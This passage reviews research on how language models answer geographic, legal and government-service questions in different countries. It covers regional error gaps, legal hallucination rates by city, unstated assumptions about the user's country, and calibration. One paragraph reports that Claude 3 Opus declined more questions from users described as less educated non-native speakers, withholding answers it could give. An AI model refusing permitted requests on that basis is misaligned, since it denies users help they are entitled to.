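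GDP here means the size of the whole economy, not income per head. In the World Bank test, GDP had little to do with a country's error, and output per worker correlated with it most strongly (−0.40). This may be because large economies generate more news, whereas every country has one unemployment rate, whatever its size. If so, models might do better on events in a big, poor country such as India than on its statistics.

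The newest models in the test were GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, which the researchers ran in April 2025. GPT-4.1 beat the older GPT-4o by 14 points over the whole period but by only 2 points on events before 2023. Its gain came mostly from events in 2023 or later, and its regional gaps remained large.

### Places within a city

An agent that has to find an office needs to know streets and buildings, which national figures and news reports rarely cover. In *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions per city from OpenStreetMap and a business database. One question tests whether a model can identify a real place in Beijing. The options are the Silver Spoon Cafe, which a language model invented, the Haidian Library, which exists, and neither. Other questions test relations between places, such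 as which roads intersect, or attributes, such as a road's length.

The researchers began with Beijing, London and New York, then added Cairo, Kabul and Sucre, in Bolivia, as cities with less online coverage. They published results for seven models on all six cities, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. Averaging those results gives this picture:

| City | All questions | Random guessing | Relations between places | Random guessing |
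|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 46.2% | 34.4% | 41.4% | 39.3% |
| Sucre | 42.3% | 34.7% | 35.1% | 37.5% |
| Beijing | 42.1% | 35.5% | 40.2% | 38.8% |
| Kabul | 40.5% | 33.6% | 34.0% | 38.7% |
| Cairo | 40.3% | 36.9% | 35.0% | 40.2% |
| London | 39.6% | 36.9% | 36.8% | 37.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate more about less-represented places, but the overall scores are weak evidence that poor cities have a disadvantage. Every model scored higher on New York than on Cairo, Kabul or Sucre, which shows that New York has an advantage. However, London came last overall, and six of the seven models did better on Kabul than on London.

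The false options may partly explain this. A language model invented the non-existent places, and if its knowledge of Kabul is poor, its fake Kabul cafés may be easy to spot. Questions about relations between places are less prone to this problem because their false options came from real places. On those questions, the models did score higher for the three richer cities than for the three poorer ones. Even so, they barely beat random guessing for New York and did worse than guessing for Kabul. Their knowledge of the layout of all these cities was so poor that the test could show little difference between them.

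### Routes

Truong, Lau and Qi (2025), in *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, tested a task closer to what an agent does. They took GPS recordings of journeys that volunteers had uploaded to OpenStreetMap, hid a stretch of each one and asked the model to fill it in. The model received a list of nearby roads and junctions, the mode of travel and the direction of movement. It chose a sequence of roads, then wrote coordinates along them.

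The score combines two percentages: how much of the real route lies within 10 metres of the model's route, and how much of the model's route lies within 10 metres of the real one. The first falls if the model misses part of the real route, and the second falls if it adds a detour.

Truong and colleagues report differences of up to 50% between Africa and North America. For DeepSeek-V3 the difference was 54 points. They attribute such gaps to training data concentrated in the West. The number of test journeys behind each regional score makes that hard to accept:

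| Region | Test journeys | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2 | 33.1 | 10.9 |
| South America | 3 | 47.4 | 30.9 |
| South Asia | 3 | 81.1 | 30.1 |
| Middle East | 30 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| North America | 53 | 67.4 | 64.6 |
| Southeast Asia | 203 | 67.4 | 60.4 |

The African score comes from only two journeys, one drive in Kenya and one in the Serengeti, which are too few to establish anything about a continent. The most striking result in the other direction is GPT-4.1's score of 81.1 on South Asia, its highest for any region, but that score comes from only three hikes, all in Bhutan. The other six models scored between 25 and 42 on those hikes. The researchers suggest that GPT-4.1 may have a bias of its own, though it may also have happened to choose the right path on one or two trails.

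The Middle Eastern result is more reliable, because all seven models scored between 28 and 41 on the region's 30 journeys, against 49 to 67 in North America. But the comparison is mostly between one Iranian district and one American city, since all 30 Middle Eastern journeys come from the area around Persepolis and 50 of the 53 North American journeys come from San Francisco.

It is also unclear why a model's memory should matter when the map is in the prompt. The Iranian map may have fewer roads, or drivers there may follow unmapped tracks. Google Maps, which scored 65.0 overall against 63.3 for GPT-4.1, could be used to test these explanations. If it also did badly around Persepolis, the cause would be the maps or the recordings and would have little to do with language models.

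### Distances and boundaries

A model can get the distance between two towns wrong because it doesn't know where they are or because it can't do the calculation. Bao, Qi and colleagues argue in *UrbanGeoEval* that existing tests mix these two failures, and they test memory and reasoning with separate sets of questions.

In *MultiGlobeQA*, Böckling, Nosova and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions with and without the necessary facts. The 46,060 questions cover 201 countries and territories and include, for example, how far apart two towns are and whether a place lies inside a district. The researchers sampled places by national income and population density so that rich cities would not dominate, and computed the correct answers from map databases. When comparing income groups, they adjusted the scores so that each group had the same mix of question types.

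The nine main models answered between 12% and 23% of the questions correctly from memory. Always giving the most common answer to each type of question would have scored 28.8%. Eight of the nine did better on high-income countries than on low-income ones, but the largest gap, for Gemini 3 Flash, was only 5.8 points. That is about a quarter of the model's overall score of 22.7%. Low scores limit how large a gap in points can be, so a small gap here doesn't mean the blind spot is small.

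The researchers then put the relevant facts, such as coordinates, into the prompt. Scores rose for nearly all the models, but low-income countries now came last for all nine, by 2.3 to 9.0 points, and the gap widened for all eight open models. If the models' only problem were that they hadn't memorized the facts, supplying them should have closed the gap. Böckling and colleagues point out that the supplied facts were uneven, since the typical high-income question came with 1.4 times as much material as the typical low-income one. They can't tell whether the models did better on high-income countries because the prompts contained more material or because the places were more familiar. Accuracy also didn't rise steadily with income, since eight of the nine models scored highest on a middle-income group.

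### Travel advice

In *Richer Output for Richer Countries*, Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi (2024) studied requests with no single right answer. They asked five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, for travel recommendations and short stories about towns in 190 countries. They measured how distinctive each response was by how rare its words were in responses about other places. A response about India that mentions dosas scores higher than one that recommends local markets and friendly people.

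Travel advice for sub-Saharan Africa was between 37% and 43% less distinctive than advice for North America, depending on the model. Richer countries tended to get more distinctive advice, but India ranked among the highest for every model, alongside Italy, Japan and the United States. Distinctiveness correlated more strongly with how often a country's name appears in the Pile, a large public training set (0.45 to 0.53), than with GDP per head (0.27 to 0.39). This is one of the few direct links between counts of training text and the quality of answers about countries, though the Pile is only a stand-in for each model's actual training data.

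Distinctive advice can still be wrong. Bhagat and colleagues tried to check whether the recommended sights were near the town, but gave up because place names are ambiguous and a sight such as the Himalayas covers a huge area. A vague answer may even be better than a specific one that includes made-up details, such as a museum that doesn't exist. GPT-4 more often replied that it didn't know a place, or that the place was not known for tourism, when the country was poor. The Llama 3 models did not systematically do this.

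### Time zones, where African places came out ahead

Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher (2025), in *Around the World in 24 Hours*, did not find the usual bias towards Western countries that they had expected. They gave eight open models the date and time in one city and asked for the time in another. Their 289 cities covered 217 countries and territories and 37 time zones, and half of them had fewer than 500,000 inhabitants. The best model, Llama3-70B, answered 56% of these questions correctly. It did best on questions involving African countries and also did well on South America and the area around Russia. North America, Oceania and Greenland were among its worst regions. The results also showed no clear pattern by income or population.

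Daylight saving time is a likely reason. Most African countries, Russia and most of South America keep the same time all year, while most of the United States and Canada change their clocks twice a year. The researchers read 200 of Llama3-70B's wrong answers to a harder version of the question, which also required adding some hours, and traced about a quarter to mishandled daylight saving. The prompts used random dates in 2023, so comparing January with July for the same Canadian cities would test this explanation.

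Llama3-70B also had stored facts that it failed to use on the harder questions. When asked directly for each city's time zone, it got 90% right. Adding the time zones to the harder questions raised its accuracy from 33% to 76%, and most of the improvement came on cities whose time zones it had already given correctly. Similarly, the newer models had stored obscure Wikipedia facts but could not always recall them.

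Familiarity with the city names still mattered. The researchers measured it by the probability each model assigned to each name in a plain sentence. Llama3-70B got about 54% right when both names were fairly familiar and 30% when both were among the least familiar. These results fit together if familiarity varies a great deal within continents, and if African clock times are easier to work out by enough to more than make up for the less familiar names.

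A model can also infer a time zone, because neighbouring countries often share one and longitude gives a fair first guess. It can't infer Niger's unemployment rate from Mali's in the same way, or the name of a registry office from facts about a neighbouring country. Thin web coverage should therefore reduce accuracy most on questions whose answers follow no regional pattern.

The true answer can also be more complicated in a well-covered country. The question "What does it cost to register a company?" has one answer in a country with a single national fee but many in the United States, where each state sets its own. A model could know far more about American fees and still be wrong more often when the question doesn't name a state.

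### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

The gap between a model's error rates for two countries can shrink in percentage points while growing in proportion. Suppose the error rate falls from 20% to 5% for one country and from 40% to 15% for another. The gap narrows from 20 points to 10, but errors about the second country go from twice as common as errors about the first to three times as common. Someone deciding whether to check an answer about the second country cares mostly about its 15% error rate.

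Among the 2023 models, better accuracy did not remove the gap. The most accurate model that Moayeri and colleagues tested had a mean error of 0.19 and a regional gap of at least 0.1, more than half its mean error. Similarly, in the 2026 results from Böckling and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash tied for the highest score from memory but had the widest income gap. They also tested a much stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1, which answered 73% of 109 questions correctly when given the facts. That sample is too small to compare income groups, and the test didn't measure memory because the model was given the facts.

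Afolabi and colleagues provide the best guide to more recent models. They found a 30-point gap on official statistics, but Claude Opus 5 answered questions about African culture and politics almost perfectly. It got 96% of the culture questions right, so its accuracy on African culture can be at most four points lower than on any other region's, and the absolute gap has nearly closed. The relative gap may not have closed as much, because if the model got 99% of American culture questions right, its errors about Africa would still be four times as common.

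The gap therefore seems to have narrowed in absolute terms for facts that encyclopedias repeat, but to remain wide for official figures. To be more certain, researchers would need to ask a 2023 model and a current one the same 2,225 World Bank questions and report both the difference and the ratio between regions.

### Answer keys, error measures and averages

An official figure is often an estimate. The World Bank population that Almeida and colleagues use for Nigeria in 2015 is 190,671,878, although Nigeria held its most recent census in 2006. Later figures are projections, and statistical agencies revise them. A model that accurately remembers an older projection will lose points, and this probably happens more often for countries with weak statistical offices. Moayeri and colleagues found that using a different year's figures changed the answer key by an average of 5.6%. Changes of that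 size can't explain a mean error of 0.46, though the changes may be larger for a few countries.

The choice of error measure has a stronger effect. Suppose one country emits 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per head, another emits 14, and a model overstates both by 0.1 tonnes. Its error is 0.5 for the first country and 0.007 for the second. Poor countries typically have very low emissions, and emissions are one of the three statistics that contributed most to the gap.

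The statistic on access to electricity has a different problem. A program that answers "100%" for every country will be almost perfect for rich countries and badly wrong for many poor ones, so it will appear to have a blind spot even though it uses no information about any of them. Sorting countries into random groups doesn't detect this. A better check would be to give the same typical answer for every country and measure the resulting gap. These effects probably exaggerate the gap without creating it, because the income groups came in much the same order for most of the 11 statistics, and a high value indicates wealth in some and poverty in others.

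The World Bank test gives each country equal weight, so Tuvalu affects the average as much as India does. The region with the second-highest error, East Asia and the Pacific, combines China and Japan with many small island states, and its average describes neither group well. Weighting countries by population would better reflect how many people receive wrong answers. No national average can show how a model performs on questions about a provincial town, which may have far less coverage than the capital.

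The hardest step is using these questions to predict how well a model will do a practical task. Claude Opus 5 did far better on African politics than on African statistics, so a country's score on one kind of question is a poor guide to its score on another. The World Bank's figures are free to download, but to test registration fees directly, researchers would need the correct fee for hundreds of provincial offices, many of which they would have to telephone.

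## Answers about local law and public institutions

An agent can give the motorcycle mechanic the wrong registration fee because it lacks the fee for his country, or because it answers as if he lived somewhere else. Asking where he lives would fix only the second problem. Researchers can rarely tell the two apart from a single wrong answer, since a model that lacks the local rule may give a foreign one even when the user has named the country. They can separate the two, as *MAPLE* does, by naming the place in some questions and not in others.

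### The same legal problem in three cities

Curran and colleagues named the place in every question. Statute books differ in size and arrangement from place to place, so testing a model on each book would not give a fair comparison. They instead borrowed functionalism from comparative law, which compares how legal systems solve the same practical problem. Their 100 problems from Reddit were split equally among housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic. In one, a tenant whose lease has ended is still waiting for a security deposit after 45 days and wants to know how long the landlord can keep it.

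The researchers put each problem to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which ran popular consumer chatbots in late 2024. Each model had to answer the question, cite a law down to the subsection and summarize that subsection. The researchers ran every prompt ten times and kept the most frequent response, which left 900 responses to check. Two of them, both qualified lawyers, looked up the cited provisions and compared them with the models' summaries. They called a summary a minor hallucination if it was right in most essential respects, and a major one if it was less accurate than that. For the responses both lawyers checked, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.66, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

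The table gives the share of responses with any hallucination, followed by the share with a major one in brackets.

| Model | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% (13%) | 58% (40%) | 55% (38%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% (25%) | 57% (36%) | 65% (46%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48% (34%) | 49% (36%) | 63% (54%) |
| All three | 45% (24%) | 55% (37%) | 61% (46%) |

Major hallucinations were almost twice as common for Sydney as for Los Angeles, and the overall association with place is very unlikely to be due to chance.

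In one of the Sydney problems, someone facing a serious criminal charge was thinking of fleeing before the final court date. The model answered that the court could decide the case in the defendant's absence and issue an arrest warrant. It cited section 176(1) of the New South Wales Crimes (Administration of Sentences) Act 1999, which it said allows a warrant when an offender on bail fails to appear. The section exists, but it lets an offender whose parole has been revoked ask the Supreme Court whether the decision was based on false or misleading information. The lawyers marked this as a major hallucination.

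Errors like this are hard for a layperson to catch. Only 0.5% of responses cited a nonexistent law, so checking that the law exists would have exposed almost none of the errors, and the user would have to read the cited section.

The lawyers graded the model's summary of the law, not its answer, so the rates do not measure how many users would have been misled. In the deposit case for Los Angeles, the model correctly answered that the landlord has 21 days but cited subsection (g)(1) for a rule that is in (h)(1). The lawyers recorded a minor hallucination, although the error would not have harmed the tenant. Major hallucinations are therefore a better guide to practical harm, though even then the answer may be right by luck or from general legal knowledge.

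The rates also understate Gemini's tendency to hallucinate when it cites a law, because they count replies that no written law applied as free of hallucination. Gemini gave such replies in a quarter of cases, while the other two models rarely did. Among responses that cited a law, Gemini's hallucination rate was 71%, compared with 54% for GPT-4o and 56% for Claude.

Curran and colleagues also recorded how many of the ten responses to each prompt were word-for-word identical. The more often a response recurred, the less likely it was to contain a hallucination, with a rank correlation of −0.89 for all hallucinations and −0.94 for major ones. These figures compare average rates at each level of repetition, from one to ten, so they show a clear trend but not how well repetition predicts whether an individual answer contains a hallucination. For GPT-4o alone, the correlation was weaker, at −0.60.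 An agent could still treat disagreement among its own answers as a reason to check them.

### National law and state law

Sydney's poor result came mostly from particular kinds of law. The statutes the models cited most often there were the Fair Work Act, a federal employment law, and the Residential Tenancies Act, which applies only in New South Wales. Hallucinations appeared in 39% of the responses that cited the Fair Work Act. The models cited the Residential Tenancies Act 32 times and never summarized it accurately.

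Rates by topic show a similar pattern:

| Topic | Los Angeles | Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 43% | 41% |
| Family | 43% | 56% |
| Housing | 55% | 79% |
| Crime and traffic | 41% | 68% |

Australia regulates employment and family matters mainly at the federal level, and crime and traffic mainly at the state level. The models did as well on employment in Sydney as in Los Angeles, and their largest shortfalls were on topics under state law. However, the level of government does not fully explain the results, because there was also a gap on family law. Each figure is based on only 75 responses.

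Curran and colleagues suggest that larger jurisdictions generate more online text about their laws. California has about 39 million people and New South Wales about 8 million. Their suggestion fits the link Kandpal and colleagues found between frequency and recall, but testing it directly would require an open model with a searchable training set.

How the law is organized may matter too. California gathers much of its law into a few large codes, and the models cited only 37 different laws for Los Angeles, against 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. A model with fewer statutes to choose from has fewer chances to pick the wrong one. But this can't explain the order of the cities, because the models cited the most laws for London and still did better on it than on Sydney. The problems also came from a largely American forum, so they may suit American law better even after being rewritten.

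All three cities are rich and English-speaking, and their laws are online. If models do this much worse on tenancy law in Sydney than in Los Angeles, they could do far worse on the rules of a Malawian district council, but comparing these three cities can't test that.

### Colombian law and government services

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on a country with less coverage in legal benchmarks. It cites a review of 41 such benchmarks that found six from Latin America, all of them Brazilian. For the paper's own benchmark, law students and the project's legal team wrote 1,042 questions, which specialists reviewed. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered the questions without web access.

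On the 305 four-option multiple-choice questions, accuracy ranged from 57.7% for Command R to 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the 737 questions that required a written answer, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1. This score mostly measures how far the statements in an answer overlap with those in an expert's reference answer. A correct but incomplete answer therefore loses marks, and a score of 0.45 doesn't mean that 45% of the answers were right. In a sample of 350 questions, only about half of the laws that models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong law or did not exist.

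Across the 15 models, those with higher scores for relevance (how directly an answer addressed the question) tended to have lower scores for correctness, with a correlation of −0.46. Qwen 2.5 72B had the highest relevance score and one of the lower correctness scores.

Consulting several models would not have helped much either. When models missed a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%, which was worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. If an agent queries three models about a Colombian rule and gets the same answer from each, all three may have made the same mistake.

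Average accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was lowest for administrative and procedural law, at 71%, and highest for labour law, at 81%. Registering a workshop is largely an administrative matter. Some of the hardest questions were unfair because they depended on a document the prompt left out or on a court ruling too recent for the models to have learned. The benchmark has no matching questions about another country, so it shows that models are unreliable on Colombian law, but not that they are worse on it than on French law. Neither this study nor the one on Los Angeles, London and Sydney covered African, South Asian or Pacific law.

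Most people dealing with the state need a deadline, a form or an address more often than a statute. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CIVI*, built 4,097 multiple-choice questions on such practical matters from 576 government web pages in the United States, Canada and Australia, drawn equally from federal, state or provincial, and local bodies. Ten models with web search averaged 65.6% on federal questions, 62.6% on state or provincial ones and 56.7% on local ones. The 8.9-point gap between federal and local questions was about twice the 4.3-point gap between the United States and Canada, the countries with the highest and lowest averages.

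Guessing can't have contributed much to these scores, because each question had eight options and the model had to select exactly the right set. Five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.7% on a sample of 150 questions, so a patient reader could find the information. Liu and colleagues suspect that local sources are sparse in training text. The questions at each level came from different pages, so local rules may also be harder to state or understand. Either way, a country's average score can hide a blind spot at the level where the mechanic has to register.

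Models can give poor answers even about a country they cover well. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), from the British non-profit the Open Data Institute, contains 22,066 questions and answers about government services, drawn from gov.uk, the website that holds much of Britain's public guidance. Leading models gave inconsistent and sometimes inaccurate answers and repeatedly failed to signal gaps in their knowledge, according to a summary of the results in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026).

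### Which country a model assumes

Unlike all of these tests, *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) did not tell the models which place the questions were about. Its 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Business registration and licensing process", mentioned no country, agency or statute. Wang and Suresh put each prompt, in English and in Chinese, to four models from American developers and three from Chinese ones. They tested the prompts with no added instruction, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give only one answer.

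An annotator who reads both languages then labelled all 2,520 responses by hand. A response counted as American if it named the United States or relied on American institutions such as the Internal Revenue Service. Other responses compared several countries or were too general to fit any one country. A second person labelled 150 of the responses and agreed with the first annotator on 83% of them.

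Averaging the published results over the seven models gives these shares:

| Instruction | English prompts answered with US rules | Chinese prompts answered with Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 51% |
| Be helpful and concise | 25% | 45% |
| Give only one answer | 74.5% | 53.3% |

Requiring a single answer tripled the use of American rules in English responses but barely changed the use of Chinese rules in Chinese ones. Without that requirement, most English responses compared countries or described general principles, which is sensible when a question names no country. The 74.5% figure therefore overstates how often an ordinary chatbot gives English-language users American rules without saying so.

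This may be more relevant to agents, because a chatbot can explain that registration differs between countries, but an agent has to open one registry's website and pay one fee. Pressure to finish the task could lead it to assume a single country, as the instruction did. An agent may also have clues that these prompts lacked, such as the user's address or the website already on the screen.

The prompt's language had more effect than the developer's country on which country's rules a model used. When the models had to give one answer, those from Chinese developers used American rules for 81% of English prompts, compared with 70% for those from American developers. Under every instruction, all seven models used Chinese rules more often when prompted in Chinese and American rules more often when prompted in English. A Chinese speaker living in Germany could therefore get Chinese rules on unemployment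 insurance, and an English speaker in Malawi could get American ones.

Wang and Suresh do not claim to know the cause. Most English text about taxes or trade unions may concern the United States, and most Chinese text on these subjects may concern China. Human feedback during training could strengthen the tendency, and companies may add hidden instructions about location. The two versions of a prompt could also differ slightly in meaning. It is unclear what would happen in Spanish, French or Arabic, which are official languages in many countries.

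*LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in everyday requests, such as one for reliable mobile phone companies. Each request came from an imaginary user in a particular location. With no information about the user, the models gave responses that suited that location about 10% of the time. In most responses, they assumed the user was in the United States or elsewhere in the West, and they tended not to ask where the user was or mention that the answer depended on the country. When the prompt stated the location, 99.7% of responses suited it. When the prompt included an earlier conversation that only hinted at the location, 83% did.

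The 10% figure is hard to interpret alone, because a model with no information about the user can't know the right country, and the result depends on which countries the researchers gave their imaginary users. The real fault is that the models so often assumed a country without saying so. The 99.7% figure also needs care, because an automated judge classified responses by the place they seemed tailored to and did not check whether the recommended companies operate there.

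### Keeping countries' rules apart

An agent may have to work with rules from several countries at once, for instance when a search for the mechanic's form returns pages from neighbouring countries. It then has to keep track of which rule applies where. *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 55 legal issues under the laws of China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China, the contract may depend on a guardian's later approval. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it. In Germany, it may require a legal representative's consent, before or after the purchase.

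When a multiple-choice question named one jurisdiction, GPT-5.6 chose the right conclusion 99.6% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 98.3%. Both also did well when each option gave three conclusions, one per jurisdiction. They did worse when they had to choose a conclusion for each jurisdiction from a pool. Claude Opus 4.8 matched every jurisdiction correctly in 86.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 in 43.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 40.5%.

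Yang and colleagues conclude that knowing the rules and matching them to the right country are distinct abilities. That is plausible, but the lowest scores look suspicious. They kept a question only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all agreed on the answer and cited suitable law. It would be odd if close successors of two of those models could no longer answer most of the matching questions. GPT-5.6 was also right about half the time for each jurisdiction, only slightly more often than for all of them together, so when it failed, it usually got every match wrong. If it had only swapped two countries' rules, it would often have got the third right. This pattern suggests a problem with the instructions or the answer format. Claude's 11-point drop may be a better guide to how much harder the matching is.

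The same filter probably inflates the near-perfect scores, since it removed questions on which good models disagreed. China, California and Germany also have plenty of legal text online. Citations remained weak even on the easiest task, in which the question named a single jurisdiction. The four leading commercial models scored between 46 and 61 there, on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missing and unnecessary sources. These models are much newer than those that invented the contents of Sydney's tenancy law, but they still struggle to cite the correct source for a rule.

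### When the system supplies the location

Many chatbots automatically add the user's location to the prompt instead of asking for it. Col and Chan measured a side effect using 100 open-ended requests unrelated to geography. Without a location, Llama 3.1-8B mentioned a place in 0.04% of its responses. When both the system prompt and the user's message contained a country, it mentioned that country or somewhere in it in 31.7%. When a user in Kiribati asked for a metaphor about time, Qwen3-8B described time there as a tide.

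The location's position in the prompt made a large difference for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the country in 16.0% of responses when it appeared in a profile above the request, but in only 3.8% when it appeared in the system's instructions. Even when the profile gave the location as "Unknown", Llama's rate rose to as much as 2.9%, and models sometimes treated the word as a place, writing of "the kingdom of Unknown".

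The experiment showed that models can give too much weight to a location they receive, though it did not test legal accuracy. This does little harm when the result is a stray mention of Kiribati in a metaphor, but a woman in Nairobi who asks how her cousin in Texas can register a business might get Kenyan rules. Researchers could test this with questions in which the user's location and the relevant jurisdiction differ.

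Personal details can also change the quality of an answer even when local rules are irrelevant. Poole-Dayan and colleagues placed short user biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, which have the same answers everywhere. For highly educated users, the stated country hardly affected the accuracy of GPT-4 or Llama 3-8B, but Claude 3 Opus was significantly less accurate for users from Iran. On the questions about misconceptions, all three models did worse for users described as less educated or as non-native speakers of English. Claude declined to answer nearly 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% without a biography.

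Those models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the biographies were caricatures, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. Still, Claude could provide the information but sometimes withheld it depending on who seemed to be asking. A developer who adds a user's location or background to the prompt should check that this detail changes only the answers that ought to depend on it.

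### Whether asking for the country is enough

Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask for the location when a question depends on local rules, or begin its answer by naming the country it describes. This takes little effort, and the results from Okite and colleagues suggest that models readily adapt once they have the location. Frequent questions about location would annoy users, especially newcomers who don't yet know the local terms, but less than filing an application based on another country's law would.

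Asking about a specific place does not give a model knowledge it lacks, however. Every prompt about Los Angeles, London and Sydney named the city, but 36% of the responses contained a major hallucination. Every Colombian prompt told the model to act as an expert in Colombian law, but about half of the citations in the sample were wrong. Local questions in *CIVI* also concerned a specific jurisdiction, and the models did worse on them than on federal questions, even with a search engine.

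Models scored near-perfectly on Chinese, Californian and German law when the question named one jurisdiction, which is the best evidence that asking might be enough. But those models only had to recognize the right conclusion among several options. The Colombian results suggest that recognizing a rule is much easier than stating it, and the mechanic's agent will have to state the fee without options to choose from.

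Naming the country in a prompt could even make an error harder to notice. If an answer mentions the Internal Revenue Service, a reader in Malawi can tell that it concerns the United States. If the prompt names Malawi, the model may give an equally baseless answer that cites a Malawian ministry and a fee in kwacha. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by asking for rules with and without naming the country and seeing which wrong answers local readers catch.

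The user's country is also often too broad a location, since a tenant in Sydney needs the law of New South Wales. How precise the location must be depends on whether the national, provincial or municipal government sets the rule, and the model may lack that information. An agent can avoid this problem by asking for the town every time, but the user then gives up some privacy. Even a full address may not be enough for someone who lives in one country and works for an employer in another, because which country's law applies is itself a legal question.

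## Whether models know when they are likely to be wrong about a place

Suppose a model answers 1,000 factual questions and reports 84% confidence in every answer. It gets 90% right on 900 questions about well-covered countries and 30% right on 100 questions about a region with little web coverage. Its overall accuracy is also 84%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, yet its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 54 percentage points for the region. The region accounts for 10% of the questions but 44% of the errors (70 of 160).

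The model gives every answer the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5. If it reported 90% for the first group and 30% for the second, its AUROC would rise to 0.70, even though it could not tell right answers from wrong ones within either group. A model can therefore give useful warnings just by recognizing which places it knows little about. To find out whether real models do this, researchers would have to ask the same questions about many places and record the model's confidence in each answer. The studies below approximate this test, but most vary the language or cover a single region.

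### Stated confidence about local facts

*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on facts that people in a particular culture might know. Native speakers wrote 1,064 short-answer questions from local sources in 11 languages, six Asian (Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai, Malay and Indonesian) and five European (English, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Russian). One question asks how many times mourners strike a gong at a funeral among the Murut people of Borneo. Another asks which article of French law makes benefit agencies compare their data every month. The researchers asked each of 21 models every question five times, in the question's original language. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers, and its grades matched human annotators' grades on 98% of a sample of 600.

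In a separate run, the researchers asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer. Most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE), in percentage points, was 34.1 for GPT-5.2, 39.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 58.9 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 68.2 for Qwen3-Next. Chen and colleagues call GPT-5.2's calibration reasonable, but it looks good only in comparison with the other models. A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer and got 66% of them right would have about the same ECE.

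Some of this overconfidence may come from how the researchers chose their questions. They first tried the questions on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao, five times each. Questions that the models answered correctly more than three times went to human reviewers, who could revise them, replace them or move them to another difficulty level. This selection can make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose such a model gives 90% confidence to 1,000 draft questions and gets 900 right. If reviewers replace 800 of those 900 because they are too easy, 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones remain. The model's accuracy on the remaining questions is 50%, although its confidence in them is still 90%.

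The size of this effect is hard to estimate. Reviewers did not discard every question that the models got right, and the final set includes an easy tier. Qwen3-Next was not used in the screening but still had the worst ECE of the models named. However, different models tend to miss the same questions, as the 15 models tested on Colombian law did, so screening with three models probably makes the test harder for all models. The comparison between models is more trustworthy than the absolute figures. Publishing the rejected draft questions and measuring the models' confidence on them too would show how large the effect was.

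The confidence prompt may also have affected the scores. It described the model as a cultural expert with encyclopedic knowledge, which could raise its stated confidence, but also included an instruction not to overstate what it knew, which could lower it. The results of this run also don't fit the main test well. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 67.9% of the questions correctly in the main test, so if it had stated 100% confidence every time, its ECE would have been 32.1, which is below the reported 39.1. Its accuracy in the confidence run was therefore probably lower. DeepSeek-V3.2 similarly answered 39.0% correctly in the main test but only 18.5% in a side experiment.

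Errors in the answer key would make models look more overconfident than they are. One published example gives 1916 as the year Brazil became a kingdom united with Portugal, but the correct year is 1815. The date may be a misprint in the paper, but if the test contains it, a model that confidently gives the right year loses points.

A more basic limitation for geography is that Chen and colleagues report each model's calibration only for all languages combined. Their results show that models are overconfident about obscure cultural facts, but not whether they are more overconfident about Thailand than about France. Each language also has its own questions, which differ in difficulty. The Japanese set leans towards old history and beliefs, and the Thai and Portuguese sets are easier. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the test leaves out Arabic, Hindi, Swahili and Turkish. Without the first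 three, it provides little evidence about many of the places where thin web coverage is most likely to matter.

### Guessing and abstaining

The main test did not ask for confidence, but models could still signal doubt by declining to answer. They differed greatly in how often they did so:

| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 2.6% | 29.6% | 69.6% |
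| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 1.7% | 43.2% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 17.8% | 34.1% | 58.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 38.8% | 21.7% | 64.5% |

GPT-5.5 answered almost every question, while Claude Opus 4.7 declined more than a third. Per 100 questions, GPT-5.5 gave about 16 more right answers and 22 more wrong ones. If declining to answer does no harm, Claude is the better choice whenever the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 0.7 times the benefit of a right one. That would usually be true of a registration fee, because the mechanic who pays the wrong amount may lose the money and his place in the queue.

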